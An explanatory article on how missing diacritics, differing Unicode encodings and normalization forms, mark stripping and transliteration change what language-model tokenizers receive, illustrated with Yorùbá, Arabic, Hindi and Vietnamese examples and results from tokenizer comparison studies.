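# Missing diacritics, Unicode normalization and transliteration as causes of error in language models

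## How marks carry meaning and how a model reads text

In Yorùbá, a language of south-western Nigeria and Benin with more than 40 million speakers, *ọjọ́* means "day", *òjò* means "rain" and *ojo* means "coward". The words differ only in the marks above and below their letters, so without those marks all three are written *ojo*. The word list of the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive has "day" and "coward", Shiota's *Yoruba-Japanease Vocabulary* (2004) has "day" and "rain", and the YorubaName.com dictionary gives the meaning of *òjò* as "rain" in its entry for the personal name *Òjòlayọ̀*.

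A diacritic is a mark added to a letter, such as an accent, a dot underneath or a vowel point. Writers often leave diacritics out, and software sometimes deletes them. Letters that look the same on screen may also have different computer codes, and many people write their language in a script other than its usual one, which is called transliteration. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It receives each of these written forms as a different input. How much that matters depends on what the change removed and how often that form appeared in the training text.

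### What the marks do

Yorùbá spelling uses accents to show the tone, or pitch, of a syllable and dots under letters to show different sounds. An acute accent marks a high tone and a grave accent marks a low one, while the middle tone normally has no mark. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yoruba Sounds and Pronunciation* illustrates this with *sùn* "sleep", *sun* "roast" and *sún* "move". The dotted vowels *ọ* and *ẹ* are more open than *o* and *e*, and *ṣ* is roughly English "sh". *Owó* "money" and *ọwọ́* "hand" have the same tones and differ only in their dots, as do *sá* "run" and *ṣá* "fade".

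Because the middle tone has no mark, *ojo* "coward" is correctly spelled without marks, and nobody can tell from the word alone whether the writer meant "coward" or left marks out. In *Yo-ByT5*, Gali and Muhammad (2026) give the similar example of *igba*, which is the correct spelling of "two hundred" and also what remains of "calabash", "time" and "garden egg" when their marks are left out.

In Arabic and Hebrew, the letters mainly record consonants, and marks supply much of the rest. *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* (Gorman and Pinter, 2025) includes the Arabic word *ʿidda*, "number", which has three letters and three marks. The marks add a short *i*, a doubled *d* and a short *a*. Without marks, the letters k-t-b can stand for *kataba* "he wrote" or *kutub* "books", among other words.

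Spelling rules differ on whether writers must include these marks. Vietnamese and standard Yorùbá require them. A 1965 revision of Yorùbá spelling by the linguist Ayọ̀ Bámgbóṣé called for tone marks in all cases, according to Túbòsún (2026), in *Yorùbá in Unicode*. Igbo, another tone language of Nigeria, conventionally leaves tone unmarked, as *A Situational Speech Synthesizer for Yoruba* (2026) notes. Arabic writers normally omit tashkīl, the marks for short vowels, doubled consonants and case endings. Hebrew writers likewise omit niqqud, the points that show vowels and distinguish some consonants. Gorman and Pinter name teaching materials and religious texts as exceptions. An Arabic news story without tashkīl is therefore correctly spelt, while a Yorùbá story without its marks is misspelt, however common the omission may be.

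Languages also differ in how often a word is ambiguous without its marks. *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (Orife, 2018) found marks on 85% of words in a Yorùbá corpus of about a million words. Of the distinct unmarked forms, 32% had two or more marked readings. The share rose to 64% for forms of one syllable, which include most verbs. An online Bible supplied over nine-tenths of the corpus, so the figures for news or chat may differ. For Vietnamese, Orife cites earlier findings that over 90% of words carry marks and that some 80% of those are ambiguous without them. An unmarked French word has on average 1.04 possible marked spellings, compared with 1.21 for Vietnamese and 1.26 for Yorùbá. Missing marks therefore seldom leave a word in doubt in French but quite often do in Yorùbá.

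### From keyboard to vector

A key press produces one or more code points, the numbers that Unicode, the international standard for computer text, assigns to characters and to separate marks. The letter *j* is U+006A, and U+0301 is an acute accent that attaches to the letter before it. One visible letter may need several code points. Unicode has a single code point for *ọ* but none for *ọ́*, so the three-letter word *ọjọ́* takes at least four code points. The Vietnamese letter *ộ* also carries two marks but has its own code point.

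Software turns code points into bytes to store or send text. A byte is eight binary digits, enough for a number from 0 to 255. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for each plain English letter and two to four for each accented letter, separate mark or character from another script. In their most compact standard form, *ojo* takes three bytes, *òjò* five and *ọjọ́* nine.

Some systems next apply Unicode normalization, which makes equivalent sequences of code points identical. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects a model's behaviour, lists "none" as a possible setting for this step and notes that a system that skips it may end up with two separate entries that both display as *é*.

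A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words, that the model processes as single items. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from frequent letter sequences in sample text. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a long list of values that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used. The model then computes with these vectors, revising each one based on the surrounding tokens.

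A person can see that *ọjọ́* is *ojo* with marks, but a model that reads text through a tokenizer doesn't receive the shapes of the letters. It receives different token numbers for the two spellings and has to learn from examples that they are related. The vocabulary can also take up a large share of the model's parameters (its adjustable values). Gali and Muhammad report that in mT5-base, a multilingual model from 2021, about 66% of the parameters belong to the vocabulary's vectors and the matching output stage. Byte-level models such as ByT5 have no learned vocabulary and read bytes directly, so they can read any spelling. But they still receive different bytes when the same text is encoded differently, and Gorman and Pinter caution that they are not immune to inconsistent encoding.

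### Four ways the text can change

| Change | Example | Does it lose information? | Would a reader notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different code for identical-looking text | *é* as one code point, or as *e* plus a separate accent | No | No |
| Removal of marks | *ọjọ́* becomes *ojo* | Yes, though context may supply it | Yes in Yorùbá and Vietnamese; in Arabic and Hebrew, unmarked text is normal |
| Addition of optional marks | Tashkīl on an ordinary Arabic sentence | No; correct marks add information | Yes, but the words stay the same |
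| Change of script | Hindi in Latin letters | Depends on the spelling system | Yes, at once |

A change in how a word is encoded is the easiest kind to overlook. Gorman and Pinter found the Hindi word for "flood" encoded in two ways within a single professionally annotated corpus. An ordinary string comparison treats the two as different words. Because no information has been lost, normalization can make them identical.

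Once *ọjọ́* has become *ojo*, no such rule can restore the marks, and a later program can only guess at the original from the surrounding words. Yorùbá readers do this all the time and usually guess correctly, but context doesn't always settle the meaning. Túbòsún worked out at least 55 English meanings for the unmarked sentence *Baba mi ni oko nla*, including "Father moved inside the big farm" and "My bronze is a big car". A real conversation would rule out most of them, but a short prompt to a chatbot may provide less context.

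Optional marks generally don't hinder a human reader, but a model may have seen few examples of marked text. Russian writers can put an accent on a stressed vowel, for example to help learners, but normally don't. In a preliminary survey of translation into Hebrew, Gorman and Pinter gave MarianNMT, a translation system from 2018, a Russian verb meaning "they fall". It translated the plain spelling correctly but translated the accented one as "grow". With a similar verb, it got the accented spelling right and the plain one wrong. Two verbs are too few to measure the effect of accents, but they suggest that extra information in the input does not necessarily help.

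Changing a text's script can both remove and add information. Everyday Hindi in Latin letters uses a single *t* for two consonants that the Hindi script distinguishes. Someone writing Arabic in Latin letters usually has to choose between *kataba* and *kutub*, and so adds vowels that the Arabic spelling omits. Yorùbá has also changed script. Before the colonial period, its writers used Ajami, a system based on Arabic script, and they had trouble with tone there too.

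The same text can also undergo more than one of these changes. Scholarly romanization (transliteration into the Latin alphabet) uses a dot to distinguish the two Hindi consonants, as *t* and *ṭ*, and a hurried typist can then leave out the dot.

### Why marks go missing

Keyboards are the obvious cause of missing diacritics. When Túbòsún, who writes for the Yoruba Names Project, first used a computer in 2001, he had to pick each marked letter of his name from a menu of symbols in Microsoft Word. No symbol combined a tone mark with a dot below, so he had to choose between them. Add-on programs could attach the second mark, but it often turned into an empty box when he moved the file to another computer. Some fonts shifted marks away from their letters. When Twitter limited messages to 140 characters, it counted four characters for *Kola* and six for *Kólá*.

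Typing Yorùbá has since become easier. The WriteYoruba keyboard for Mac and Windows came out in 2016. According to *Marking Contour Tones in Yorùbá* (2026), Google's Gboard now offers the high and low tone marks on all seven Yorùbá vowels, and its gaps are mainly in the rarer signs for rising and falling tones. But the same paper describes a culture of omitting marks in journalism, religious publishing and digital signs. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues, 2021) names the BBC's Yorùbá service among the outlets that ignored diacritics.

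Keyboards cannot be the whole explanation, because Shiota observed in 2004 that handwriting also often showed no tone at all. Limited schooling is part of the explanation, since few people receive formal teaching in written Yorùbá. *A Situational Speech Synthesizer for Yoruba* describes those who cannot produce tone marks as a significant population. Leaving out the marks is also an old habit. The Yorùbá prayer book of 1850 had no diacritics, and two years later the secretary of the missionary society behind it defended the choice, arguing that marks might hinder people learning to read.

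Writers may leave out a mark to save a keystroke. Polish writers, for example, may type *l* for *ł* because they are in a hurry or lack the right key. *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá* (2025), a review of ten years of research, reports that omitting diacritics in electronic text is typical of most languages that use them. Search engines give writers another reason to leave marks out. Túbòsún marks the tones in the name of every author he cites, but concedes that readers who want to find those authors will have to search for the plainer spellings.

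Software removes marks that writers did type. The usual method, stripping, first splits marked letters into base letters and separate marks, then deletes every code point in the Unicode category for such marks. Its effect depends on how Unicode encodes each writing system. Stripping keeps the dots that distinguish Arabic *s* from *sh*, because they are part of the letters, but deletes the dot that makes the same distinction in Hebrew, because it is a separate mark. It also leaves Polish *ł* unchanged, because Unicode does not treat it as *l* plus a stroke.

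Developers have removed diacritics from text even in languages that need them. In Greek, the accent distinguishes *νόμος* "law" from *νομός* "county", but GreekBERT, a Greek language model from 2020, was trained on text without diacritics. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to remove the marks. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026), a study of Arabic word structure, removed them from its test texts to match everyday writing, and accepted that this would erase contrasts carried only by short vowels or doubled consonants.

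These omissions shape what models learn, because models train largely on text as people write it. In 2018 Orife described the vast majority of Yorùbá text on computers as free of diacritics. Such text uses *ojo* for "day", "rain" and "coward", so a model trained on it may handle unmarked input well. Gorman and Pinter even cite a 2025 test by Buhnila in which BioMistral, a medical language model from 2024, defined Romanian terms more successfully without their diacritics, the more common spelling in everyday use.

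Missing diacritics in training data affect a model's writing more than its reading. Adelani and colleagues point out that a translation system might learn to turn unmarked Yorùbá into correct English, since context can settle the meaning. It cannot learn to produce correct Yorùbá from examples that lack the marks. Users can seldom check whether the text a model learned from had them. Gorman and Pinter found that it was often difficult to determine how developers had prepared the training data, even for models with detailed documentation.

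## Identical-looking text with different code

The last letter of *ọjọ́*, an *o* with a dot below and an acute accent, has four possible encodings in Unicode, which all look the same when a font displays them correctly.

| Parts of the letter | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dotted *o*, accent | U+1ECD U+0301 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Plain *o*, dot, accent | U+006F U+0323 U+0301 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
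| Plain *o*, accent, dot | U+006F U+0301 U+0323 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Accented *o*, dot | U+00F3 U+0323 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The first letter, *ọ*, has two encodings of its own, so the whole word has eight. The keyboard and software determine which encoding a file contains. A keyboard with a key for *ọ* will probably produce the first row of the table, and a program that attaches a dot to an existing *ó* will produce the last. Unless a program normalizes the text first, a model can receive any of eight different inputs for the same word.

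### Canonical and compatibility equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the official specification, defines two ways different code can count as the same text. One is canonical equivalence, which applies to sequences that represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. The four encodings of *ọ́* are equivalent in this sense. So are the ångström sign (U+212B) and the Scandinavian letter *Å* (U+00C5), which have separate code points only because older character sets had both.

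Compatibility equivalence is weaker and covers characters that represent the same thing but may look or behave differently, such as *²* and *2*, or the joined *ﬁ* used in printed books and the two letters *fi*. Arabic letters change shape according to their position in a word. Fonts normally choose the shape, but Unicode also has separate code points for the individual shapes, so Arabic has many such pairs.

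The four normalization forms differ in which kind of equivalence they use and whether they join marks to letters or keep them separate. The K in two of the names stands for "compatibility", because C already stood for "composition".

| Form | Equivalence | Letters and marks | *ọ́* becomes | *2⁵* becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | Canonical | Joined where possible | U+1ECD U+0301 | *2⁵* |
| NFD | Canonical | Separate | U+006F U+0323 U+0301 | *2⁵* |
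| NFKC | Compatibility | Joined where possible | U+1ECD U+0301 | *25* |
| NFKD | Compatibility | Separate | U+006F U+0323 U+0301 | *25* |

The last column shows the risk of the K forms, which turn 2⁵ (32) into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that these forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Gorman and Pinter, however, recommend any of the four forms, provided that developers use it consistently. That is sound advice for accents and vowel marks, since all four forms remove the inconsistency, but poor advice for text that contains formulas.

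NFC is the usual choice. The World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content, and *Stringalign* (2026), a paper presenting a tool for evaluating automatic transcription, describes it as suitable for most research. Plain English text is identical in all four forms because none of them changes the 128 ASCII characters. A developer who tests a system only on such text will therefore not notice a missing normalization step.

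### Decompose, reorder, recompose

The same algorithm produces all four forms. With the four-byte encoding of *ọ́*, an accented *o* followed by a dot, it works as follows:

1. **Decompose.** Software looks up each code point in Unicode's data files and replaces it with its parts, repeating the lookup until nothing splits further. U+00F3 becomes a plain *o* and an acute accent, which gives *o*, accent, dot.
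2. **Reorder.** Each of these marks has a number, its combining class, which is 220 for the dot below and 230 for the acute accent. Software sorts the marks on each letter from low to high, which gives *o*, dot, accent. This is NFD.
3. **Recompose.** Starting from the letter, software checks whether the letter and a following mark have a code point of their own. Plain *o* and the dot do, so they become U+1ECD. Dotted *o* and the accent do not, so the accent stays separate. The result, U+1ECD U+0301, is NFC.

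The other three encodings match this one after the second step, and therefore also after the third. For NFKC and NFKD, the first step also replaces compatibility characters such as *⁵*.

Sorting never swaps two marks of the same class, because such marks usually stack in the same place and their order affects how the letter looks. An *E* with a macron and then a grave accent above it is not equivalent to an *E* with a grave accent and then a macron.

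For Vietnamese *ậ*, which has a circumflex and a dot below, recomposition goes one step further. The letter *a* and the dot combine into *ạ* (U+1EA1), which then combines with the circumflex into *ậ* (U+1EAD), a single code point of three bytes. In NFD the same letter takes three code points and five bytes. *Ọ́* has no single code point in either upper or lower case. In 2001 the Unicode Consortium fixed the combinations that NFC may join, to keep existing text stable, so NFC would still use two code points for *ọ́* even if a future version of Unicode added a single one.

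Every normalization form splits some letters that have a single code point. Hindi *क़*, a *q* sound, can be one code point (U+0958) or the letter *क* followed by a dot. The specification excludes it from recomposition, along with certain other letters of Indian scripts, Tibetan and Hebrew, so NFC splits it and it grows from three bytes to six. *Stringalign* recommends NFC partly because the text is "as compact as possible", but NFC lengthens the Hindi letter and uses five bytes for *ọ́* when a four-byte encoding exists. According to the specification, the composed forms need not give the shortest result, because finding it can take too much computation.

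Joining two normalized strings can produce text that is no longer normalized. If one string ends in *ó* and the next begins with a combining dot below, each string can be in NFC, but the joined text isn't. A program that builds a prompt from several pieces, or collects a model's answer token by token, has to normalize again after joining them.

Many look-alike characters also remain distinct after normalization. Unicode encodes Latin *a* and Cyrillic *а* as different characters, and no normalization form merges them. Some Yorùbá text has a short vertical line under the vowel (U+0329) instead of a dot (U+0323). The two marks are hard to tell apart in a small font, but they stay different in all four forms. The K forms do convert styled characters, such as circled letters, to ordinary ones, and all the models in *TokSuite* struggled with such styling.

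### Mixed encodings in annotated corpora

The Hindi word for "flood", *बाढ़*, ends in one of these dotted letters. Gorman and Pinter found it encoded in two ways in the Hindi Dependency Treebank, a corpus in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure of each sentence. To measure how much this hurts accuracy, they trained a parser called UDPipe on the treebank. A parser identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on and the type of relation between them. Its usual measure of accuracy, the labelled attachment score, is the percentage of words for which it gets both right.

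UDPipe scored 87.09 with the original text. Gorman and Pinter then converted the training and test text to NFKC, kept every other setting and trained it again, and the score rose to 87.38. The conversion takes one line of code and removed about 2% of the parser's errors.

The paper attributes the gain to NFKC joining the dot to its letter. NFKC actually separates the two, because the dotted letter is on Unicode's composition exclusion list. The explanation still holds in substance, since NFKC converts both encodings of "flood" to the same sequence of characters.

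The experiment is modest evidence about language models. UDPipe is a small parser of the 2010s that relies heavily on whole words, so splitting a word's examples between two spellings directly reduces its accuracy. A language model that processes parts of words may be less affected. The paper gives one score per condition, without repeated runs to show how much the score varies by chance. The treebank's maintainers corrected the encoding after Gorman and Pinter reported the problem.

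Gorman and Pinter also found that Arabic corpora differ in the order of marks. In *ʿidda*, "number", the doubled *d* carries two marks, a *shadda* for the doubling and a *fatḥa* for the short *a*. The Prague Arabic Dependency Treebank puts the *fatḥa* first, which is Unicode's standard order and the one all four normalization forms produce. The Arabic Broadcast News Transcripts put the *shadda* first. Both orders display identically, but combining the two corpora without normalizing them would give two versions of every word with this pair of marks. Gorman and Pinter expect the same kind of harm as in Hindi but did not measure it.

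### Deleting every nonspacing mark

Stripping deletes the characters that Unicode classifies as "nonspacing marks", which take up no width of their own. The normalizers in Hugging Face's tokenizer library, which many open models use, can strip these marks. Unicode defines the category by how a mark sits on the line, regardless of how much it matters to a reader, so the effects of stripping vary widely between languages.

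| Original | After removal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá *ọjọ́* "day" | *ojo* "coward" | Both dots and the accent are gone |
| Vietnamese *đường* "road" | *đuong* | The bar of *đ* remains |
| Arabic *سأل* "he asked" | *سال* "it flowed" | The hamza is gone |
| Hindi *कुल* "total" | *कल* "yesterday" or "tomorrow" | The vowel *u* is gone |
| Hindi *की* "of" | *की* "of" | Nothing changed |

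Like the Polish *ł* discussed earlier, Vietnamese *đ* has no decomposition in Unicode's data, so stripping marks leaves it unchanged. A Vietnamese writer who types without marks would normally write *duong*, but stripping produces *đuong*. Researchers who use this method to imitate unmarked Vietnamese may be testing a spelling that hardly anyone types. Gorman and Pinter describe a more thorough method from Náplava and colleagues (2018), which uses the official names of characters. It shortens the name of *ł*, "Latin small letter L with stroke", to "Latin small letter L", which gives *l*. The same rule turns *đ* into *d*.

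The Arabic case is more serious because the hamza in *أ* represents a consonant, a catch in the throat, and unlike tashkīl it belongs to the normal spelling of a word. Unicode decomposes *أ* (U+0623) into a plain *alif* and a hamza mark (U+0654), which it puts in the same category as the short vowels. A developer who decomposes the text and deletes that whole category, intending to remove only tashkīl, will remove the hamza too. Three different words, *أن* "that", *إن* "if" and *آن* "time", all become *ان*. Deleting the tashkīl marks by their individual code points, without decomposing the text first, avoids this.

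In Hindi and other South Asian languages, many vowels are written as signs attached to a consonant. The Hindi sign for long *ī* takes up width to the right of its consonant, so Unicode classes it as a spacing mark, and stripping diacritics leaves it in place. The signs for *u* and *e* sit below and above the consonant, and stripping deletes them. The Hindi word for "of" is *का*, *की* or *के*, depending on the noun that follows. Stripping arbitrarily leaves the first two unchanged but reduces the third to the bare letter *क*. It also deletes the virama, a sign that cancels a consonant's built-in vowel, so *हिन्दी* "Hindi" becomes *हिनदी*, roughly "hinadi". Removing French accents does far less damage, because stripping Hindi also removes ordinary vowels.

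Some cleaning routines also delete invisible characters. Malayalam and Telugu use a zero-width non-joiner to stop neighbouring consonants from merging into a combined shape, and Marathi and Sinhala use a related character. Gorman and Pinter cite Kirov and colleagues' (2024) finding that both characters were missing from the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from 2021. Gorman and Pinter suspect a cleaning step that removed too much. *TokSuite* lists the tokenizers of two older multilingual models, mBERT and XGLM, as also removing or replacing zero-width characters.

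### What NFC did for otherwise identical models

The best evidence on normalization in language models comes from *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, October 2026). The study trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with the same design, training data and number of training tokens, varying only the tokenizer. In each of three pairs of tokenizers, the only difference was that one converted text to NFC before tokenizing it.

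Their measure, bits per byte, shows how well a model predicts text. At each token, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The cost of that token is −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs one bit and a token with a probability of one quarter costs two. The score adds up these costs and divides by the length of the original text:

bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / number of bytes

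Lower scores are better. Dividing by the number of bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable, since one tokenizer may split a sentence into 20 tokens and another into 30. The bytes have to be counted in the original text, as Meister and colleagues point out, because normalization can change their number.

They tested the models on FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, and averaged the results over 31 languages. They also tested them on held-out text from the same sources as the training data. To see how much scores vary by chance, they retrained some models with different random starting values. They counted a difference as larger than chance if it was at least 2.83 times the standard deviation of the scores from those runs.

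| Rule for splitting text before tokenization | Change with NFC, 31-language average | Change ÷ standard deviation | Change with NFC, held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | −0.0019 | 1.65 | +0.00022 |
| Claude's, as reverse-engineered | −0.0036 | 3.08 | −0.00033 |
| GPT-4o's, with digits grouped from the right | −0.0038 | 3.22 | +0.00002 |

NFC improved the 31-language average in all three pairs, and in two of them by more than chance would explain. The gain is small, though. German sentences in FLORES+ average 159 bytes, so an improvement of 0.0038 bits per byte would save about 0.6 bits on a whole sentence. Training the tokenizer only on English text worsened the 31-language average by 0.0386 bits per byte, about ten times as much.

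The differences on the held-out text were well within chance, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of it is English, mathematics or computer code, where NFC changes little. The 31-language average weights Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic and English equally, but it doesn't show which of them gained.

Part of the improvement may also come from how it was measured. Without normalization, a model has to predict which encoding of *é* comes next as well as the letter itself. NFC leaves only one encoding, which makes the task slightly easier even if the model understands the language no better. The experiment applied NFC in both training and testing, so it did not show how a model handles an encoding that was rare in its training data. None of the 31 languages is African, so the experiment did not test Yorùbá's two-part letters.

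### Which tokenizers normalize their input

Most of the tokenizers that researchers have compared leave the text as it is. *TokSuite* lists the setting for 14 of them:

| Normalization | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| NFC | Qwen-3, Aya |
| NFKC | XGLM |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| None | Llama-3.2, GPT-4o, Gemma-2, Tekken (from Mistral), Phi-3, BLOOM, Comma, GPT-2, mBERT, ByT5 |

Meister and colleagues likewise list no normalization for the tokenizers of LLaMA-3 and Mistral-Nemo. They also include a pattern based on a newer probe of Anthropic's production tokenizer for Claude, and they combine this pattern with NFD. That may mean Claude's tokenizer separates marks from letters, but they do not say so outright.

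Tokenizers built with the same software can differ in whether they normalize text. SentencePiece, a widely used program that Google researchers released in 2018, applies a variant of NFKC by default, and XGLM's tokenizer keeps this default. But developers can turn it off, and Gemma-2's tokenizer, also built with SentencePiece, does not normalize text.

These tokenizers date from 2025 or earlier. No similar comparison appears to exist for the open models of late 2026, so each model's settings have to be checked separately. This is easy for many open models because the published tokenizer file has an entry for the normalizer. Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation for its tokenizer library, lists NFC as an option. For closed models, users depend on what the company discloses or on testing the model from outside.

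One good reason not to normalize text is that a model whose tokenizer applies NFC never receives the original encoding, so it cannot reproduce it exactly. This could matter for a file name or a password. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) tested this with SCRIPT-BPE, a tokenizer that uses NFC. Of the 155,063 characters it supports, NFC changed 1,120, or 0.7%. Most of these are duplicate Chinese characters that Unicode keeps for compatibility with older standards, but they also include the dotted Hindi letters. NFKC loses considerably more information. For example, it turns *2⁵* into *25*. For everyday questions and answers, NFC does almost no harm.

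It is much less clear how much a model loses without normalization. No published experiment appears to have compared a language model's answers to the same prompts in NFC and NFD, whether for a frontier model of 2026 or an older one. Studies of tokenization tend to remove the difference before counting tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which measures how many tokens African languages need in leading models, first converts all its text to NFC. That makes the languages comparable, but a user who pastes in Yorùbá text in NFD may get a different count, since the letter *ò* takes two bytes in NFC and three in NFD.

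Comparing a model's answers to composed and decomposed versions of a prompt would be pointless with Qwen-3's tokenizer, because it converts both versions to the same tokens. The tokenizers of Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o produce different tokens for the two versions, and the outcome probably depends on how much decomposed text was in the model's training data.

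## How tokenizers split marked and unmarked words

Normalization can give every copy of *ọjọ́* the same sequence of code points, but a model still receives *ọjọ́* and *ojo* as different tokens. A tokenizer usually has a single token for a common spelling and splits a rare one into several smaller pieces. Most current tokenizers choose their tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a data compression method.

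### Byte-pair encoding step by step

BPE starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text. Each merge adds one token to the vocabulary, and the process stops when the vocabulary reaches a size that the developer has chosen. Suppose the sample contains only three words, where *oju* is the unmarked spelling of *ojú* "eye":

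| Word | Occurrences | Starting pieces |
|---|---|---|
| *ojo* | 10 | o, j, o |
| *oju* | 5 | o, j, u |
| *ọjọ́* | 1 | ọ, j, ọ, accent |

The accent counts as a separate piece of *ọ́*. BPE then makes these merges:

1. The pair *o* + *j* occurs 15 times, *j* + *o* ten times and *j* + *u* five times. Each pair in *ọjọ́* occurs once. BPE joins *o* and *j* into *oj*.
2. The pair *oj* + *o* now occurs ten times and *oj* + *u* five times. BPE creates *ojo*.
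3. The pair *oj* + *u* occurs five times, so BPE creates *oju*.

The vocabulary now has eight tokens. If the developer set the limit at eight, BPE stops before joining any part of *ọjọ́*.

| Token | o | j | u | ọ | accent | oj | ojo | oju |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The tokenizer processes new text by splitting each word into its starting pieces and applying the merges in the order it learned them. *Ojo* becomes the single number 7, while *ọjọ́* becomes 4, 2, 4, 5. The two sequences share no numbers, so nothing in the input shows that *ọjọ́* is *ojo* with marks added.

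A model trained on the same text adjusts the vector for token 7 ten times, and that vector represents only *ojo*. The text contains *ọjọ́* only once. In a larger corpus, the vectors for *ọ*, *j* and the accent would also be used for every other word that contains them, so none of them could represent "day". The model would have to learn the meaning from the whole sequence, with very few examples. The vector for *ojo* gets more training, but its examples may mix sentences about days, rain and cowards.

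A larger vocabulary would only partly help. Three more merges would give *ọjọ́* a token of its own, but the model would still have only one example of it. When Meister and colleagues tested one of their models on Tamil tokens of 15 to 19 bytes, its loss was 1.13 bits per byte on tokens it had seen at most 100 times and 0.54 on those it had seen more than 1,000 times. Rare words are harder to predict in any case, so having fewer examples may not explain the whole difference.

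Real tokenizers are trained on gigabytes of text in many languages, and most start from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters. A frequent misspelling can therefore get its own token, and *TokSuite* gives the English typo "teh" as an example. An unmarked spelling that most writers use can get one too. Text in other languages may also help with Yorùbá. *Ọ* is also a Vietnamese letter, so a tokenizer trained on a lot of Vietnamese probably has a token for it.

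Before any merging, tokenizers usually cut text into chunks, roughly at spaces and punctuation, and BPE never merges across a cut. One of the rules that Meister and colleagues tested groups separate marks with punctuation rather than letters. Under that rule, the accent in *ọjọ́* always splits off, so the word cannot become a single token however often it occurs.

*TokSuite* compares the Turkish word *ineğin* ("the cow's"), which contains the marked letter *ğ*, with the misspelling *inekin*. BLOOM's tokenizer splits the misspelling into two tokens but the correct word into four, two of which are the separate bytes of *ğ*. The tokenizer of mBERT, a Google model from 2018, also splits the misspelling into two tokens, but it replaces the whole correct word with a single "unknown" token, so the model cannot identify the word the user wrote.

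### Reading bytes directly

Byte-level models such as ByT5 never meet an unknown word. ByT5's fixed vocabulary has only 259 entries, enough for the 256 bytes and a few control tokens, and each byte gets its own vector. The table below shows what the model receives, with each byte written as two hexadecimal digits:

| Spelling | Bytes |
|---|---|
| *ojo* | 6F 6A 6F |
| *ọjọ́* in NFC | E1 BB 8D 6A E1 BB 8D CC 81 |
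| *ọjọ́* in NFD | 6F CC A3 6A 6F CC A3 CC 81 |

In NFC, *ojo* and its marked spelling share only the byte 6A, the letter *j*. In NFD, the marked spelling contains all three bytes of *ojo* in order, with the marks between and after them. A byte-level model might therefore connect the two spellings more easily in NFD, although this is a guess based only on the encoding.

The drawback is that the token sequences are longer, so they take more computation and less text fits into the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. According to *TokSuite*, ByT5's tokenizer averages 4.40 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word, while XGLM's averages 1.23 and 1.36.

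Newer byte-level designs such as the Byte Latent Transformer learn to group bytes into longer units, which shortens the sequence inside the network and reduces the compute they need. But the groups still depend on which sequences were common in training.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Published models differ in size and training data as well as in their tokenizers, so comparing two of them does not show what the tokenizers contribute. For *TokSuite*, researchers therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, the same mix of training text and the same starting values for any token their vocabularies shared. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

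The test has 40 simple multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", with Paris, London, Berlin and Rome as choices. Native speakers translated them into the four other languages and then changed the wording or spelling as real users might. The researchers measured the relative loss of accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on changed questions) / accuracy on original questions

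A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a drop of 0.25. A negative drop means the model did better on the changed questions.

On changes to diacritics, the average drop was 0.44, ranging from 0.33 with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 0.55 with Llama-3.2's. On keyboard and romanization changes it was 0.31. The detailed results show how much these averages combine:

| Change | Language | Average drop |
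|---|---|---|
| **Diacritics** | | **0.44** |
| Optional vowel marks added | Farsi | 0.41 |
| Latin letters with tone marks | Chinese | 0.49 |
| **Keyboard and romanization** | | **0.31** |
| Latin letters without tone marks | Chinese | 0.60 |
| Latin letters | Farsi | 0.55 |
| Arabic keyboard | Farsi | 0.43 |
| English keyboard | Italian | 0.18 |
| English keyboard | Turkish | 0.16 |
| Digits in place of some letters | Farsi | 0.12 |
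| Traditional instead of simplified characters | Chinese | 0.11 |
| **Listed separately** | | |
| Wrong accent, such as *é* for *è* | Italian | 0.10 |

The 0.44 figure comes from adding marks, not from losing them. Farsi uses the Arabic script and normally omits short vowels, so the marked questions contained more information than the originals. The models answered about 78% of the original Farsi questions correctly, and a relative drop of 0.41 leaves about 46%. Guessing would give 25%.

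BPE helps explain the loss. A vowel mark comes between two consonants, so merges the tokenizer learned for adjacent consonants no longer apply. But splitting cannot be the whole explanation. The model with ByT5's tokenizer processes single bytes with or without the marks, yet its drop on the Farsi questions was 0.42, almost exactly the average. It handled ordinary spelling mistakes better than most, with a drop of 0.06 in English against an average of 0.14. Marked Farsi was probably hard for all the models mainly because their training data contained so little of it.

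The Chinese result is harder to interpret. Pinyin, the standard romanization of Chinese, can show tones with accents, but the paper's only baseline accuracy for Chinese is for questions in Chinese characters. If the drop of 0.49 for pinyin with tone marks is relative to that baseline, most of it may come from the change of script. Pinyin without tone marks had a larger drop, 0.60, which suggests that the marks may have helped.

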